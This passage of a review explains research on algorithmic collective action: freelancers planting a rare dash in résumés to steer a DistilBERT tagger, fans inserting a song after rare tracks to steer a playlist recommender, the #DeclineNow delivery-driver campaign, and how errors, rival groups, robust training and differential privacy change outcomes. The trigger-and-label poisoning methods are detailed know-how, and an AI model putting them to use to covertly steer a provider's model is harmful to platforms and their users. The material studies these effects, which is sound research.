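Hardt and colleagues tested the two planting strategies on 29,783 résumés, using 25,000 for training and 4,783 for testing. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to assign the ten skill tags. The dataset's compilers had taken the skills from the opening of each résumé, so the researchers deleted the first 20 words of each to keep the task from being trivial. After five passes through the training data, the model got about 97% of the individual tags right. Larger models were no more accurate.

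The researchers chose three target tags: "database administrator", which applied to 11% of the résumés, "web developer" (23%) and "software developer" (50%). Their signal was a small dash that appeared nowhere else in the collection. They trained the model more than 2,000 times with groups of different sizes, then inserted the dash into every test résumé. They counted how often the model included the target tag among its predictions and how often it ranked that tag first.

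In one version, the researchers picked random résumés, added the dash and changed the label to the target. After they altered fewer than 125 résumés, well under 0.5% of the training data, the model gave almost every test résumé the target tag and ranked that tag first. In the other version, they changed only the text, and only in résumés that already had the target tag. They had to alter about 10% of those before the model reliably included the tag, and even then it did not consistently rank the tag first.

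That 10% corresponds to about 275 résumés for database administrators, 575 for web developers and 1,250 for software developers. Hardt and colleagues describe this as a few hundred résumés, which fits the two rarer tags but not the most common one. Freelancers who add the dash only to résumés that deserve the "software developer" tag would need about 5% of the training data, more than ten times as many résumés as a group that also changes labels. Because the tags here come from the résumés themselves, changing a label would often mean claiming a skill the freelancer doesn't have.

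The figures for software developers are also less impressive than they look. Half of the résumés already have this tag, so the model would give it to about half of the test résumés without any campaign.

Three further tests broadly supported the theory. The researchers suspected that the text-only strategy failed to control the top prediction because some kinds of résumé almost never have the target tag, which makes p too small. To test this, they gave random labels to a random part of the training data, so that every tag was possible for every kind of résumé. Even a small amount of this noise greatly increased the strategy's success. A provider with unreliable labels may therefore be easier to steer.

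Both strategies worked less well after one pass through the data than after five, as expected if a less thoroughly trained model has a higher ε. Varying the spacing of the dashes from every 10 words to every 50 made little difference. The theory predicts this too, because the dash is equally rare in other people's résumés however often members use it.

The theory does not explain why a group needed dozens of résumés. Nobody outside the group used the dash, so ξ was zero in the training data. The formula for changing both text and labels then guarantees complete success to even a single person, as long as ε is below 0.5. In practice, a model trained on a single example of a pattern will probably not learn it. Hardt and colleagues' theorem assumes the provider knows the whole distribution of the data, and it uses ε to stand for everything that goes wrong in learning from a finite sample. The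 experiment is therefore the better guide to how many people a real campaign needs, but it used only one collection of résumés. It cannot show whether a platform with 25 million résumés would require 125,000 of them (0.5%) or only about as many as this one did.

### The conditions behind the guarantees

In both the theorems and the experiment, success is measured on data that contain the signal. A freelancer who helps train the model to respond to the dash but leaves it out of their own résumé gains nothing. The method is therefore of little use to people who cannot edit the data used to evaluate them, such as borrowers whose bank relies on records from other companies.

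The theorems also assume that members are a random sample of the population. Battiloro and colleagues consider this reasonable when a group forms for reasons unrelated to its data. But Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who join a campaign often differ from those who don't. A campaign against SUVs, for example, will probably include few SUV owners, so it may have hardly any examples of the cases it wants to influence. Battiloro and colleagues show that similar guarantees hold for unrepresentative groups, but weaken in proportion to how much the group differs from the population. The résumé experiment did not test this, because the researchers chose the altered résumés at random, either from the whole collection or from those with the target tag.

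Another assumption is that everyone follows the instructions exactly. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how this might fail. Some members may insert the wrong character every 20 words, while others put the right character in the wrong places.

Even a disciplined and representative group would struggle to use the original formula, because its members cannot observe ξ, Δ or ε. They may want some assurance before they risk altering their data. Gauthier and colleagues derived guarantees that a group can calculate from its own pooled records and the total number of users, once it assumes a value for ε. They tested these guarantees on a simulated platform with a million cars, where a group wanted SUVs with certain features to be rated "Poor". The group calculated that it needed about 10% of users, but just under 5% was enough in the simulation.

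The guarantee was too cautious because the group had to allow for errors in its estimates. A group that makes up the same share of users has more members on a larger platform, so it can estimate more precisely. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. Their conclusion holds for what a group can know in advance, but a group must also recruit many more people to reach 1% of a large platform's users.

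The theorems also don't cover what members ultimately want, which may be better pay. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) uses a simple model to connect the theorems to earnings. Suppose a platform promotes some offers, promotion adds β to what an offer earns, and the signal has no other effect on earnings. Members then earn at least β · S(α) more on average than they would if the platform promoted no offers. If the signal is rare enough that ξ is at most half of α, the gain is at least β/2.

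This comparison overstates the campaign's benefit, since the platform would have promoted some members anyway. If half of them already had a valuable tag, only the other half could gain from the dash. The model also keeps β fixed however many people succeed, although a tag is worth less to each person when everyone can get it. Members also have to weigh any gain against the drawbacks of taking part.

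Finally, the provider in this model trains on whatever data it receives and never looks for a campaign. A real provider could search for characters that appear in a regular pattern in only a few résumés, find the dash, and delete it before training. Under the formula, a group needs fewer members if its signal is rarer, but a rarer signal is also easier to detect in such a search. Battiloro and colleagues note that training methods designed to protect privacy can also reduce a collective's success, so some providers may weaken a campaign without looking for one.

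## 2024: fans and a song recommender, drivers and delivery pay

In 2024, researchers studied music fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song and delivery drivers who want better pay. Freelancers in the 2023 study benefited from the dash only if they put it in their own résumés, but the fans need the service to suggest the song to strangers who know nothing about the campaign. The rule that sets the drivers' pay may not learn from data at all. The results suggest that a few hundred playlists in a million could be enough for the fans, while nearly all the drivers may need to join.

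### One song in each playlist

Streaming services such as Spotify and Deezer suggest songs to add to a playlist a user has started. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, ran Deezer's recommender on real playlists and found that 10% of artists received 80% of the recommendations. They then tested whether fans could get the recommender to suggest a new song by adding it to their existing playlists.

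The recommender, described in *A Scalable Framework for Automatic Playlist Continuation on Music Streaming Services* (2023), represents every song as a list of numbers. It represents a playlist by combining the numbers for its songs, taking their order into account. Training adjusts the numbers so that, given the first few songs of a playlist, the song that came next scores higher than songs that aren't in the playlist. To make suggestions, the recommender scores the catalogue against a user's playlist and recommends the songs with the highest scores.

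Fans can therefore influence which songs lead the model to predict theirs next. But if the service recommends 50 songs, the song in 51st place gets no recommendations. Fans can get a song onto the list by raising its score a lot in a few situations, whereas raising it slightly in thousands of situations may achieve nothing.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner allow each member only one edit to a playlist. They call this the authenticity constraint. If a member changes playlist p into p′, the constraint is

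Lev(p, p′) ≤ 1,

where Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. Adding a song is one edit. Moving a song that is already there takes two, a deletion and an insertion, so it breaks the rule.

The playlists in the experiment had 66 songs on average, so adding one song changes them little and members give up very little. The one-song limit also distinguishes the plan from earlier attacks on recommenders, which typically used fake profiles or changed playlists much more. However, the limit doesn't restrict who makes the edit, so an attack using fake accounts could also meet it.

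### Where to put the song

Members still have to decide where in the playlist to put the song, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested two strategies. In the popular-song strategy, called InClust, members pool their playlists, find the song that appears most often and insert the new song directly before it. They repeat this with the remaining playlists until they have used them all. The songs that lead up to the same popular song tend to be alike, so the group places the new song after similar sequences of songs.

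In the rare-song strategy, DirLoF, each member inserts the new song right after the song in their playlist that is least common on the platform. Almost half of the songs in the Spotify data occur only once. If the new song follows one of these, the model has hardly any other evidence about what should come next, which is the same reason the freelancers' dash worked.

This explanation is incomplete, because a song in one playlist will almost never appear in a stranger's. The strategy presumably works because the model treats similar songs alike, so what it learns about one obscure song carries over to others. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner looked inside the model only for the popular-song strategy. With that strategy, the new song usually reached the top 50 in the situations the group had targeted, but it generally did not when they put it at random places in the same playlists.

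### How often the model recommended it

For the experiment, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used a public version of the model that Deezer had deployed to its users. They took 980,000 playlists that Spotify users in the United States had made between 2010 and 2017, added the new song to a random fraction α of them, and trained the model on the result. They then gave the model the first one to ten songs of each of 10,000 other playlists, which the group had not altered, and counted how often it recommended the new song.

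Success, S(α), is the share of these 10,000 recommendation lists that include the song. To compare groups of different sizes, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner divide the gain by the share of playlists that the group changed:

Amplification = (S(α) − S(0)) / α.

S(0) is zero here because the song is new. An amplification of 1 means that the song is as common in the recommendation lists as in the training playlists, and anything higher means that the group has disproportionate influence. The averages over five runs were:

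| Where members put the song | 0.02% of playlists | 0.1% of playlists | 0.2% of playlists |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in the playlist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eighth in the playlist | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| At a random place | 0 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| After the rarest song | 22.8 | 16.4 | 10.7 |

A group with 0.02% of the playlists has about 200 of them. With an amplification of 22.8, the song appears in about 0.46% of the test recommendation lists (0.02% × 22.8), or 46 out of 10,000. A group five times as large that put the song at random positions would get it into only about 0.34% of the lists.

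The highest average amplification was about 25, for a group with 0.025% of the playlists. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also mention a group of only 60 playlists that reached up to 25. An average song that occurs equally often in the training data gets about a fortieth as many recommendations as the promoted song, because the model seldom recommends songs this rare.

Fixed positions hardly work. The first position does poorly because the model learns to predict what follows other songs, and nothing comes before the first one. The reason is less clear for later positions. Random placement may do better because it sometimes puts the song after a rare one by chance, which would also fit its erratic results. At 0.1% of playlists, its amplification had a standard deviation of 4.5, larger than the average.

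Larger groups get more recommendations in total but fewer for each playlist they change. Increasing the group tenfold, from 0.02% to 0.2% of playlists, raises the song's share of lists from 0.46% to about 2.1%. The popular-song strategy starts to work at around 0.1% and does better than the rare-song strategy for larger groups. At 2% of playlists, the popular-song strategy's amplification is about 10, which puts the song in roughly a fifth of all lists.

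As with the résumés, a better-trained model was easier to steer. The rare-song strategy had almost no effect after one pass through the training data, but after twelve passes the amplification was about 26. Changing the model's technical settings made little difference. Members therefore don't need to know in detail how the recommender works, as long as it has learned the patterns in the data well.

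The fans do need to know which songs are rare on the whole platform, and they can't learn this from their own playlists. As a substitute, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner used the play counts that Spotify displays in a web browser, which anyone could collect. They gathered these in 2024, at least seven years after users made the playlists. Even so, a group with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information, and a group with 0.1% achieved about half.

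### Effects on listeners and other artists

Every recommendation list that includes the new song leaves out another. To measure the effect on the service, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner hid the later part of each test playlist and checked how well the recommendations matched it. They combined the two strategies for this test, using popular songs where they could and rare ones elsewhere. Even when the group had more than 3% of the playlists, the new song displaced one that the listener would have wanted in fewer than 15% of the lists it entered.

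The damage was small partly because the recommender is often wrong. On a measure that would be 1 if every recommendation matched the hidden songs or their artists, it scored about 0.28 with or without a campaign, so a new song usually replaces a poor recommendation. Campaign members' own recommendations did not get worse either, which removes one reason for fans not to join.

Other artists together lost as many recommendations as the new song gained, but the losses were spread over songs of all levels of popularity, and no artist lost much. Only one group of fans was acting, however. If every artist's fans did the same, they would compete for the same places, and the largest groups could change the most playlists. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that popular artists could use the method to increase their lead.

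The paper illustrates the possible benefit with an artist who earns $40 from 10,000 streams and would earn $1,000 with an amplification of 25. This assumes that streams would increase 25-fold, which the experiment did not show. Amplification measures how often a song is recommended relative to its share of the training playlists, not relative to its earlier audience, and listeners can skip a recommended song.

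Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested all of this offline by changing stored playlists, retraining the model on their own computers and examining its output. No listener heard the song, and no company tried to detect the campaign. They also chose the group's playlists at random, whereas real fans of an artist tend to have similar tastes. On a live service, the effect could appear quickly, since *A Scalable Framework for Automatic Playlist Continuation on Music Streaming Services* describes retraining on a schedule such as once a day. It might also fade quickly if listeners left the song out of their own playlists.

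### Refusing orders under $7

DoorDash, the largest food delivery company in the United States, pays drivers per delivery and lets them refuse any order. Two drivers in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, noticed that when one driver refused an order, the app offered it to another for slightly more. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021). The group urged members to refuse any delivery paying less than $7, when the minimum was $3. By April 2021 it had 40,000 members, and Levy was refusing about 99% of the orders he was offered.

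When a driver refuses an order, its pay rises by 25 cents for the next driver offered it. A driver who refuses low-paying orders when nobody else does therefore loses work without getting the higher pay.

Sigg and colleagues modelled the campaign to see who would gain from it. Their platform follows a fixed rule and learns nothing from refusals. They based the rule on drivers' observations, since DoorDash has not published its own. One order arrives each minute, and the platform offers it to a random idle driver at a base pay of $4. After each refusal, it adds $0.25 and again picks an idle driver at random, possibly the same one. A driver who accepts is busy for 30 minutes. Members hold out for $7, while everyone else accepts the first offer they get.

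For an order to reach $7, drivers must refuse it

Z = (7 − 4) / 0.25 = 12 times.

Only members refuse, so a member gets the order on the 13th offer only if all 13 offers go to members. If members always make up a fraction q of the idle drivers, the probability of this is q¹³. That is about 1 in 8,000 if members are half of the idle drivers, about 25% if they are 90%, and still only about 50% if they are 95%.

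The fans needed 0.02% of playlists because they could choose situations in which almost nobody else was supplying examples. The drivers have no such choice, and a single non-member can end the run of refusals at any point by accepting the order for less than $7.

However, members usually make up a larger share of idle drivers than of all drivers, because non-members accept whatever they are offered and so are more often out on a delivery. This helps the group, since members can hold out for $7 while non-members are busy.

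### Who gains from the refusals

Sigg and colleagues prove that the campaign always raises drivers' average earnings, whatever the group's size. The result is less impressive than it sounds because it follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, under which refusals can only increase what an order pays and never reduce the number of deliveries. In reality, customers might cancel when food is late, or the company might change the rule.

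Whether drivers earn more by joining depends on how many drivers there are. With one order a minute and 30 minutes per delivery, 30 drivers can handle every order. If there are 30 or fewer, at most one is idle at a time, so a driver who refuses an order is offered it again until it pays $7. Members then earn $3 more per delivery than non-members, or $6 more an hour at two deliveries an hour. Non-members gain nothing from the campaign. With so few drivers, they don't really need a group, because each driver could refuse low offers alone.

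With more than 30 drivers, several are idle at once and outsiders begin to benefit from members' refusals. The table shows hourly earnings when 90% of drivers take part, minus the $3.60 per delivery that Sigg and colleagues subtract for fuel and maintenance. The figures for 30 drivers follow exactly from their theorems. The members' and outsiders' figures for 40 and 90 drivers are rough calculations from the same rules.

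| Number of drivers | Without a campaign | Members | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $0.80 | $6.80 | $0.80 |
| 40 | $0.60 | about $4.90 | about $3.00 |
| 90 | $0.27 | about $1.90 | about $3.10 |

With 40 drivers, the four outsiders are nearly always busy with deliveries that pay around $5, so members get most of the orders, at $7. With 90 drivers, members still get most of the orders, but 81 people share them, and each spends most of the hour waiting, while outsiders wait much less. Everyone earns more than before, but each member would earn more still by leaving the campaign and letting the others refuse.

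The smaller the group, the less competition it can withstand. Members are sure of getting some orders only if drivers outside the group cannot handle all the work. If half of the drivers take part, this requires fewer than 60 drivers in total. The condition that guarantees joining is worthwhile is stricter. Sigg and colleagues also simulated a platform that offers each order to only ten of the idle drivers. Joining was then worthwhile for somewhat smaller groups, but the overall pattern was the same.

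Many platforms have far more workers than jobs. Sigg and colleagues cite a study of a large Asian city that found between 200 and 650 ride-hailing drivers for fewer than 75 jobs. In such a market, a campaign like #DeclineNow would mostly benefit the workers who didn't join it.

### Working in shifts

Sigg and colleagues suggest that members could reduce the oversupply themselves by working at different times. If a fraction α of N drivers belong to the group and split into s shifts, the number on the road at any time falls to

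N − (α − α/s)N.

If 81 of 90 drivers were members and they split into four shifts, about 20 members and 9 non-members would be on the road at a time. That is just below the 30 drivers needed to handle all the work, so members could hold out for $7 on every order and earn $6.80 an hour instead of about $1.90. Their share of active drivers would fall from 90% to about 70%, but this would no longer matter because they would not be competing for orders.

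Each member would still work six hours a day. But in the model an order arrives every minute, day and night, whereas people mostly order food at mealtimes. Members assigned to the early morning shift would have little to do and would be tempted to work at dinner time as well. Better pay might also attract new drivers to the platform. In the simulations, shifts helped only if the group was large enough, and the more drivers there were, the larger the group had to be.

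Shifts also take much more organisation than refusing orders, which each driver can do alone. Sigg and colleagues suggest building an app to coordinate working times and help members trust one another.

### What the real campaign achieved

Nobody has reliably measured the effect of #DeclineNow. Members told Bloomberg News that they had raised pay in several parts of the country, but Bloomberg found no dependable way to check this claim.

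The most specific figures come from a test that drivers ran themselves. According to VICE's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*, drivers who accepted every order earned $12.41 an hour before expenses, while those who refused low-paying orders earned $21.15. Each figure is based on a little over nine hours of work. Sigg and colleagues treat the test as evidence that the strategy works.

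The drivers' test compared two ways of working on the same platform. It is evidence that drivers earn more by being selective, but a driver can be selective without any campaign. Real orders differ in distance and tips, so someone who refuses a bad one may soon be offered a better one. Some #DeclineNow members used an old version of the app that showed them tips the current version hid. Finding out whether the group raised pay would require comparing what similar orders paid in places with many members and places with few.

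Some evidence suggests that refusals raise the pay offered for an order. DoorDash says base pay depends partly on an order's "desirability", according to KQED's *Why some DoorDash drivers are on strike*. Sigg and colleagues quote the activist James Farrar, who reported that Deliveroo's offer for one delivery rose from £6.04 to £9.20 after a 90-minute refusal.

There is no sign that the minimum went up. KQED reports that DoorDash's base pay started at $2 and that drivers remembered a minimum of $3. A driver writing in Fortune (2023) said base pay was $2.50 for short trips and up to $3.50 for longer ones. The campaign may still have worked, since it aimed to raise the pay for an order after the first offer. But the driver also described DoorDash combining an order that had no tip with a better one, which makes low-paying orders harder to refuse.

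The company had other ways to discourage refusals. It gave "Top Dasher" status to drivers who accepted at least 70% of offers. Among other benefits, this status let them work when the app was limiting the number of drivers. The company also recruited new drivers with bonuses, and the law professor Veena Dubal told Bloomberg News that these recruits acted like strikebreakers because they knew nothing about the campaign. In an interview for *What if gig workers could train the algorithms that determine their pay?* (McCarty Carino, 2021), Lindsey Cameron, who studies gig work at the Wharton School, said the strategy could work in small areas with few drivers, like the Lehigh Valley, but that new drivers or a change to the app could undo it. Cameron's view agrees well with the model, in which the number of drivers matters most.

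### When joining is worthwhile

Hardt and colleagues' condition for joining helps to compare the drivers with the fans. The condition is S(α) > c / (1 − γ), where S(α) is members' gain, c is what a member gives up by joining, and γ is the fraction of the gain that outsiders also get.

In the case with 40 drivers, the campaign raises members' earnings by about $4.30 an hour and outsiders' by about $2.40, so γ is about 0.56. Suppose losing Top Dasher status costs members $1 an hour. Joining is then worthwhile, because the $4.30 gain exceeds the required $1/0.44, or about $2.27. If losing the status cost $2 an hour, the gain would have to exceed about $4.55, and drivers would do better to stay out. The company can therefore stop such a campaign from growing by rewarding drivers who accept more orders, without changing how it sets pay.

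With 90 drivers, outsiders gain more than members do. Hardt and colleagues assume that γ is at most 1, but here it is about 1.7, so joining would not be worthwhile even if it cost nothing. If everyone's gains grew by the same proportion, the outsiders' advantage would grow too.

The organisers of #DeclineNow tried to solve this problem with social pressure. Members took pride in low acceptance rates, and moderators suspended people who questioned the $7 rule. Josie Lindström, a former moderator who told Bloomberg News of suspending hundreds of people, eventually left because the atmosphere had become toxic. Dubal thought shaming might explain some of the campaign's success, because people rarely stick to such plans without a penalty for breaking them. But suspension punished open disagreement, so a driver who quietly accepted a $4 order could stay in the group.

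Fans also have a γ close to 1, since they can enjoy an artist's success whether or not they helped. But they give up less than the drivers do. A driver who refuses a $4 order may need the money for rent, while a fan can add a song in a moment, or even faster with software, and may want it in the playlist anyway. If c is zero or negative, a fan has no reason to stay out, even when the group is too small to achieve anything. The rare-song strategy needs only a few hundred such people in a million.

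## 2024 to 2026: what weakens a group's effect

To succeed, those few hundred fans would all have to put the right song in the right place without interference from a rival group, and the streaming service would have to train its recommender in the usual way. The freelancers' plan depends on similar conditions, and it also requires members to know things about other people's data that they can't observe. Since 2024, researchers have dropped these assumptions, usually one at a time and often with the same résumé task. Mistakes, rivals and privacy protection can each raise the number of people a group needs, while some training methods lower it for small groups. Few experiments combine these conditions, so nobody knows how much influence a group keeps under all of them at once.

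### Members who make mistakes

Karan and colleagues model imperfect coordination by splitting the group in two. A fraction α₁ of the population follows the instructions and produces the data P₁. Another fraction, α₂, gets something wrong and produces P₂. With α = α₁ + α₂, the provider trains on

P = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + (1 − α)P₀.

The harm from mistakes depends on two further quantities. One is κ, the share of the faulty data that carries the signal anyway. The other is Δ₂, which measures how strongly those data favour some label other than the target. For an ideal classifier,

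S(α₁) ≥ 1 − (α₂/α₁) · κ · Δ₂ − ((1 − α)/α₁) · ξ · Δ.

The last term, resistance from outsiders, comes from the original bound, and the middle term is new. Suppose 40% of the members insert the dash correctly but all claim the same wrong tag. Then κ and Δ₂ are both 1, α₂/α₁ is two thirds, and the guarantee drops by 67 percentage points. If only 10% make this mistake, it drops by 11 points. Members who insert the wrong character have a κ of zero, so they count as non-participants in the formula.

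Karan and colleagues then ran the experiment with 20,000 training résumés. Members were supposed to insert a curly bracket after every twentieth word, but some used a different character, such as a question mark, or placed the bracket at random. In one version, members who used the wrong character also claimed a random tag. The researchers repeated each condition 15 times.

A group with about 100 résumés, or 0.5% of the total, succeeded almost 100% of the time when its members made no mistakes. When up to half of them got both the character and the tag wrong, success fell to just under 60%. When they got only the character wrong, success fell only slightly. Misplacing the right character did less damage than using the wrong one in the right places, which fits the earlier finding that the spacing of the dashes hardly matters.

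A smaller group could also do better than a larger one if it made fewer errors. A group with 0.25% of the résumés and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate. The larger group had about 60 correct résumés and the smaller one about 45, so the larger group's faulty résumés must have reduced its effect. The formula does not predict this, since a wrong character has no overlap with the signal. Presumably the model treats any odd mark after every twentieth word as much the same pattern. Wrong characters would then weaken the pattern if they came with random tags, but still support it if they came with the right tag.

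An organiser who has to choose should therefore make sure members understand which label to claim before recruiting more. The experiment may understate the problem because its members made mistakes independently. In a real campaign, one garbled message could mislead a whole chat group in the same way, and those members would then teach the model a consistent rival pattern.

### Rival groups

A second group with its own aims can do the same kind of harm, on purpose or by accident. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* describes tests with pairs of groups that inserted characters into résumés and changed the tags. In one test, the groups wanted different tags and used different characters, neither of which appeared anywhere else in the data. The groups still interfered with each other because the model's tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes, treated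 the two characters as identical. In effect, they were attaching different tags to the same signal. One group needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed.

Two groups did not noticeably hurt each other when they wanted the same tag and used different characters, or when they wanted different tags but used characters that occasionally appeared in ordinary résumés. In the second case, when both groups were small, each did slightly better than it would have alone.

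This complicates the advice to choose the rarest possible signal. Tokenizers of this type have a fixed vocabulary and typically give every character outside it the same code. Two groups that each choose a mark nobody uses may therefore pick marks that the model cannot distinguish. A group can avoid this if it knows which tokenizer the provider uses, but it would usually have to guess.

The researchers also studied a film recommender, in which groups of 10, 20 or 50 people gave ten films the highest or lowest possible rating. Two groups that promoted their own favourites helped each other. A group that promoted films and a group that demoted films hindered each other, even though the researchers had picked groups with tastes as far apart as possible. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

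*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to any number of groups. Its example is a city that uses a classifier to choose one climate measure for each neighbourhood, partly from residents' posts on a forum. A waterfront association might document floods and ask for rain gardens, while associations elsewhere want shade trees or cooling centres. All of them want the city to adapt to climate change, but they may teach the classifier contradictory things.

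For an ideal classifier, rivals reduce a group's guarantee by at most

(overlap) × (combined size of groups with other targets) / (the group's own size),

where the overlap is the largest share of any other group's altered data that carries this group's signal. A 1% group that faces rivals with a combined 2% loses up to 20 points if the overlap is 10%. It loses nothing if the overlap is zero, however large the rivals are.

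This formula doesn't count allies as rivals, but it doesn't count their support either. The statistical version that Battiloro and colleagues published in 2026 does include that support. Suppose four groups each have 10% of the users. If they attach the same label to the same signal, they count as one group with 40%. If their signals don't overlap, each has only its own 10%. If they attach different labels to the same signal, they cancel each other out and none has any guarantee.

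Battiloro and colleagues calculated the guarantees for almost 292,000 combinations of group sizes and targets on a simulated platform with 500,000 records. The average guarantee was 97% when four groups of similar size all wanted the same label, and close to zero when each wanted a different one. The groups made up 40% of the population in every case, so these figures are better evidence of the value of agreement than of what a real campaign could achieve.

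To use the new bound, a group needs to know how much the others' data conflict with its own. Battiloro and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this:

- The platform or a trusted third party could publish the total conflict without revealing any one group's plan.
- A group that knows only the total size of the others could assume that they all oppose it. But unless outsiders already favour its label, this gives a guarantee only to a group larger than all the others combined.
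- A group that knows which plans the others might choose could use the average conflict over those plans. This gives an estimate and not a guarantee, and the estimate is too optimistic if the others choose a plan that conflicts more than average.

Publishing figures that help groups steer a provider's system is the most useful of these options, but also the least likely, because the provider has little reason to do it.

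When Battiloro and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on simulated data and US census records that two groups had altered, success was at least as high as the bound in 118 of 120 tests. Both exceptions involved logistic regression, a simple model that could not represent the pattern in the data. But many of the bounds were easy to meet, and in 17 of the 60 configurations the bound did not guarantee any success.

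### Estimating the chances in advance

Even without rivals, members have to estimate how common their signal is among outsiders. The guarantees that Gauthier and colleagues derived from pooled records allow for sampling error with a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality. If n members pool their data, the margin of error for a single share is

R = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. At a 5% risk, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 members and 0.39 points for 100,000. A hundred times as many members make the estimate only ten times as precise.

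This margin is far too wide for rare signals, which are the ones a small group needs. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's million users look through their own résumés and none finds the dash. Hoeffding's inequality lets them conclude that at most 1.2% of the population uses it. With ξ at 1.2%, the original bound gives a 1% group no guarantee of success. But an exact calculation from the same evidence gives an upper limit of 0.03%, and the bound then guarantees 97% success. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events and that sharper inequalities would fit into the same framework.

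The looseness helps explain why their simulated group overestimated how many members it needed. In another test, the group wanted the platform to label certain SUVs "Excellent", which it already did for all of them. The group would have succeeded at any size, yet the calculations gave a small group no guarantee of success. A cautious group that relied on them would therefore often give up on a campaign that would have worked.

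Pooled data can also help a group choose its plan. Gauthier and colleagues introduced a goal called unplanting, in which the group tries to stop the model from giving a certain label and accepts any other label instead. The easiest replacement is the other label that is already most common for that kind of car. In the simulation, 2,000 randomly chosen members pooled their records to find this label, and the whole group then submitted it. When fewer members pooled their records, the choice of label became erratic. When many more did, too little independent data remained for calculating the guarantee. The group calculated that unplanting needed about 10% of users, but about 3% was enough.

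Choosing a separate replacement label for each kind of car gave better guarantees than using one for all cars, but the difference was small because "Good" was the runner-up for most cars. A group that already knows its field might guess the runner-up label without statistics.

### Training that favours neglected groups

The early theory treats the provider's model as a nearly ideal classifier, however it is trained. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) showed that the training method can make a large difference to a group's effect.

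Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can do badly on a minority and still score well. A provider that worries about fairness may use distributionally robust optimisation, a family of methods for getting good performance on every part of the population. One such method first trains a weak model to find the examples it gets wrong, then trains again with λ times as much weight on those examples.

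A small group's data look like a neglected minority. The weak model has not learned the planted pattern, so it gets most of the group's examples wrong, and the second round gives them extra weight. Ben-Dov and colleagues express this as an effective size:

α_eff = α · (λe_C + 1 − e_C) / (λe + 1 − e),

where e_C is the weak model's error rate on the group's data and e is its error rate on all the data. In an invented example, λ is 20 and the weak model gets 10% of all examples wrong. If it gets 80% of a 1% group's examples wrong, the group counts as if it had 5.6% of the data. A group with 20% of the data has probably taught even the weak model its pattern. If the weak model gets only 2% of that group's examples wrong, the group counts as if it had 9.5%.

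Ben-Dov and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos in ten categories. The group changed every second pixel in every second row too slightly to see. Compared with ordinary training, robust training made small groups succeed more often and groups above roughly 10% of the data succeed less often. On a simpler artificial dataset, the crossover was at about 20%. Most real campaigns would be well below either figure, so a provider that used robust training for fairness would strengthen them.

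Another robust method, which changes the weights repeatedly during training, gave much less stable results. When a group's photos made up 30% of the training data in a collection of bird pictures, its success swung between almost none and almost complete from one pass through the data to the next. The outcome therefore depended on when the provider stopped training. Providers usually decide this by checking the model's accuracy on a validation set, which is data they keep out of training. When the validation set contained none of the group's photos, the most accurate version of the model was one on which the campaign had no effect.

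With ordinary training, a 10% group achieved almost full success whichever validation set was used. But a company that combines the robust method with old or hand-picked validation data could defeat a campaign without noticing it.

Ben-Dov and colleagues also found that groups can benefit from the way most models learn. Gradient descent tends to find simple patterns first and may miss complicated ones. A group's signal may already occur in other people's data, where a complicated pattern ties it to a different label. An ideal classifier would learn that pattern, and the group would need enough data to outweigh it. A real model may not learn it, which makes the signal effectively unique. But the group would have to know which patterns the model misses and make its own pattern simple enough for the model to learn.

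### Differential privacy

Robust training gives more weight to unusual data, while privacy protection tends to give it less. A trained model can reveal details of the records it learned from. Differential privacy limits this by requiring that no single record make much difference to the result. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let d and d′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

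Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε is the privacy budget, not the classifier's imperfection, which Hardt and colleagues also call ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, adding or removing one person's record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance for exceptions, δ. At ε = 15, the factor is over three million, so the formal guarantee is very weak.

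The definition of differential privacy restricts individuals much more than groups. If one person's influence is limited to ε, the influence of k people is limited to kε. At ε = 1, 100 freelancers acting together could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰, so the limit rules out practically nothing. A provider could therefore satisfy the definition and still have a model that a group can steer. The usual method of achieving privacy weakens the group, rather than the definition itself.

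In ordinary training, each record pushes the model's parameters in the direction that would reduce the error on that record. The private version, DP-SGD, clips each record's push to a maximum strength, C, and adds random noise to the combined push at every step.

Clipping hurts small groups because they often depend on extreme data. In the invented example of the delivery company, 1% of drivers had to report 330 minutes each to raise the estimated time by 3 minutes. If the company capped every report at 60 minutes, those drivers could raise it by only 0.3 minutes. Noise then hides part of the remaining effect, but it doesn't grow with the group, so a larger group's effect can exceed it.

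Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, worked out what this does to a group that wants to move the model to particular parameter values. After T training steps, the remaining distance is, with high probability, at most

(1 − ηB)ᵀ · D₀ + V.

D₀ is the starting distance, η is the step size, B is the strength of the group's pull, and V is the effect of the noise. More training shrinks the first part towards zero but does not remove V. Doubling the noise doubles V, while a larger group makes both parts smaller. A lower C weakens the group's pull but also reduces the noise, which the method scales to C. This result extends a theorem by Hardt and colleagues, and both assume that the group can see the model at every step.

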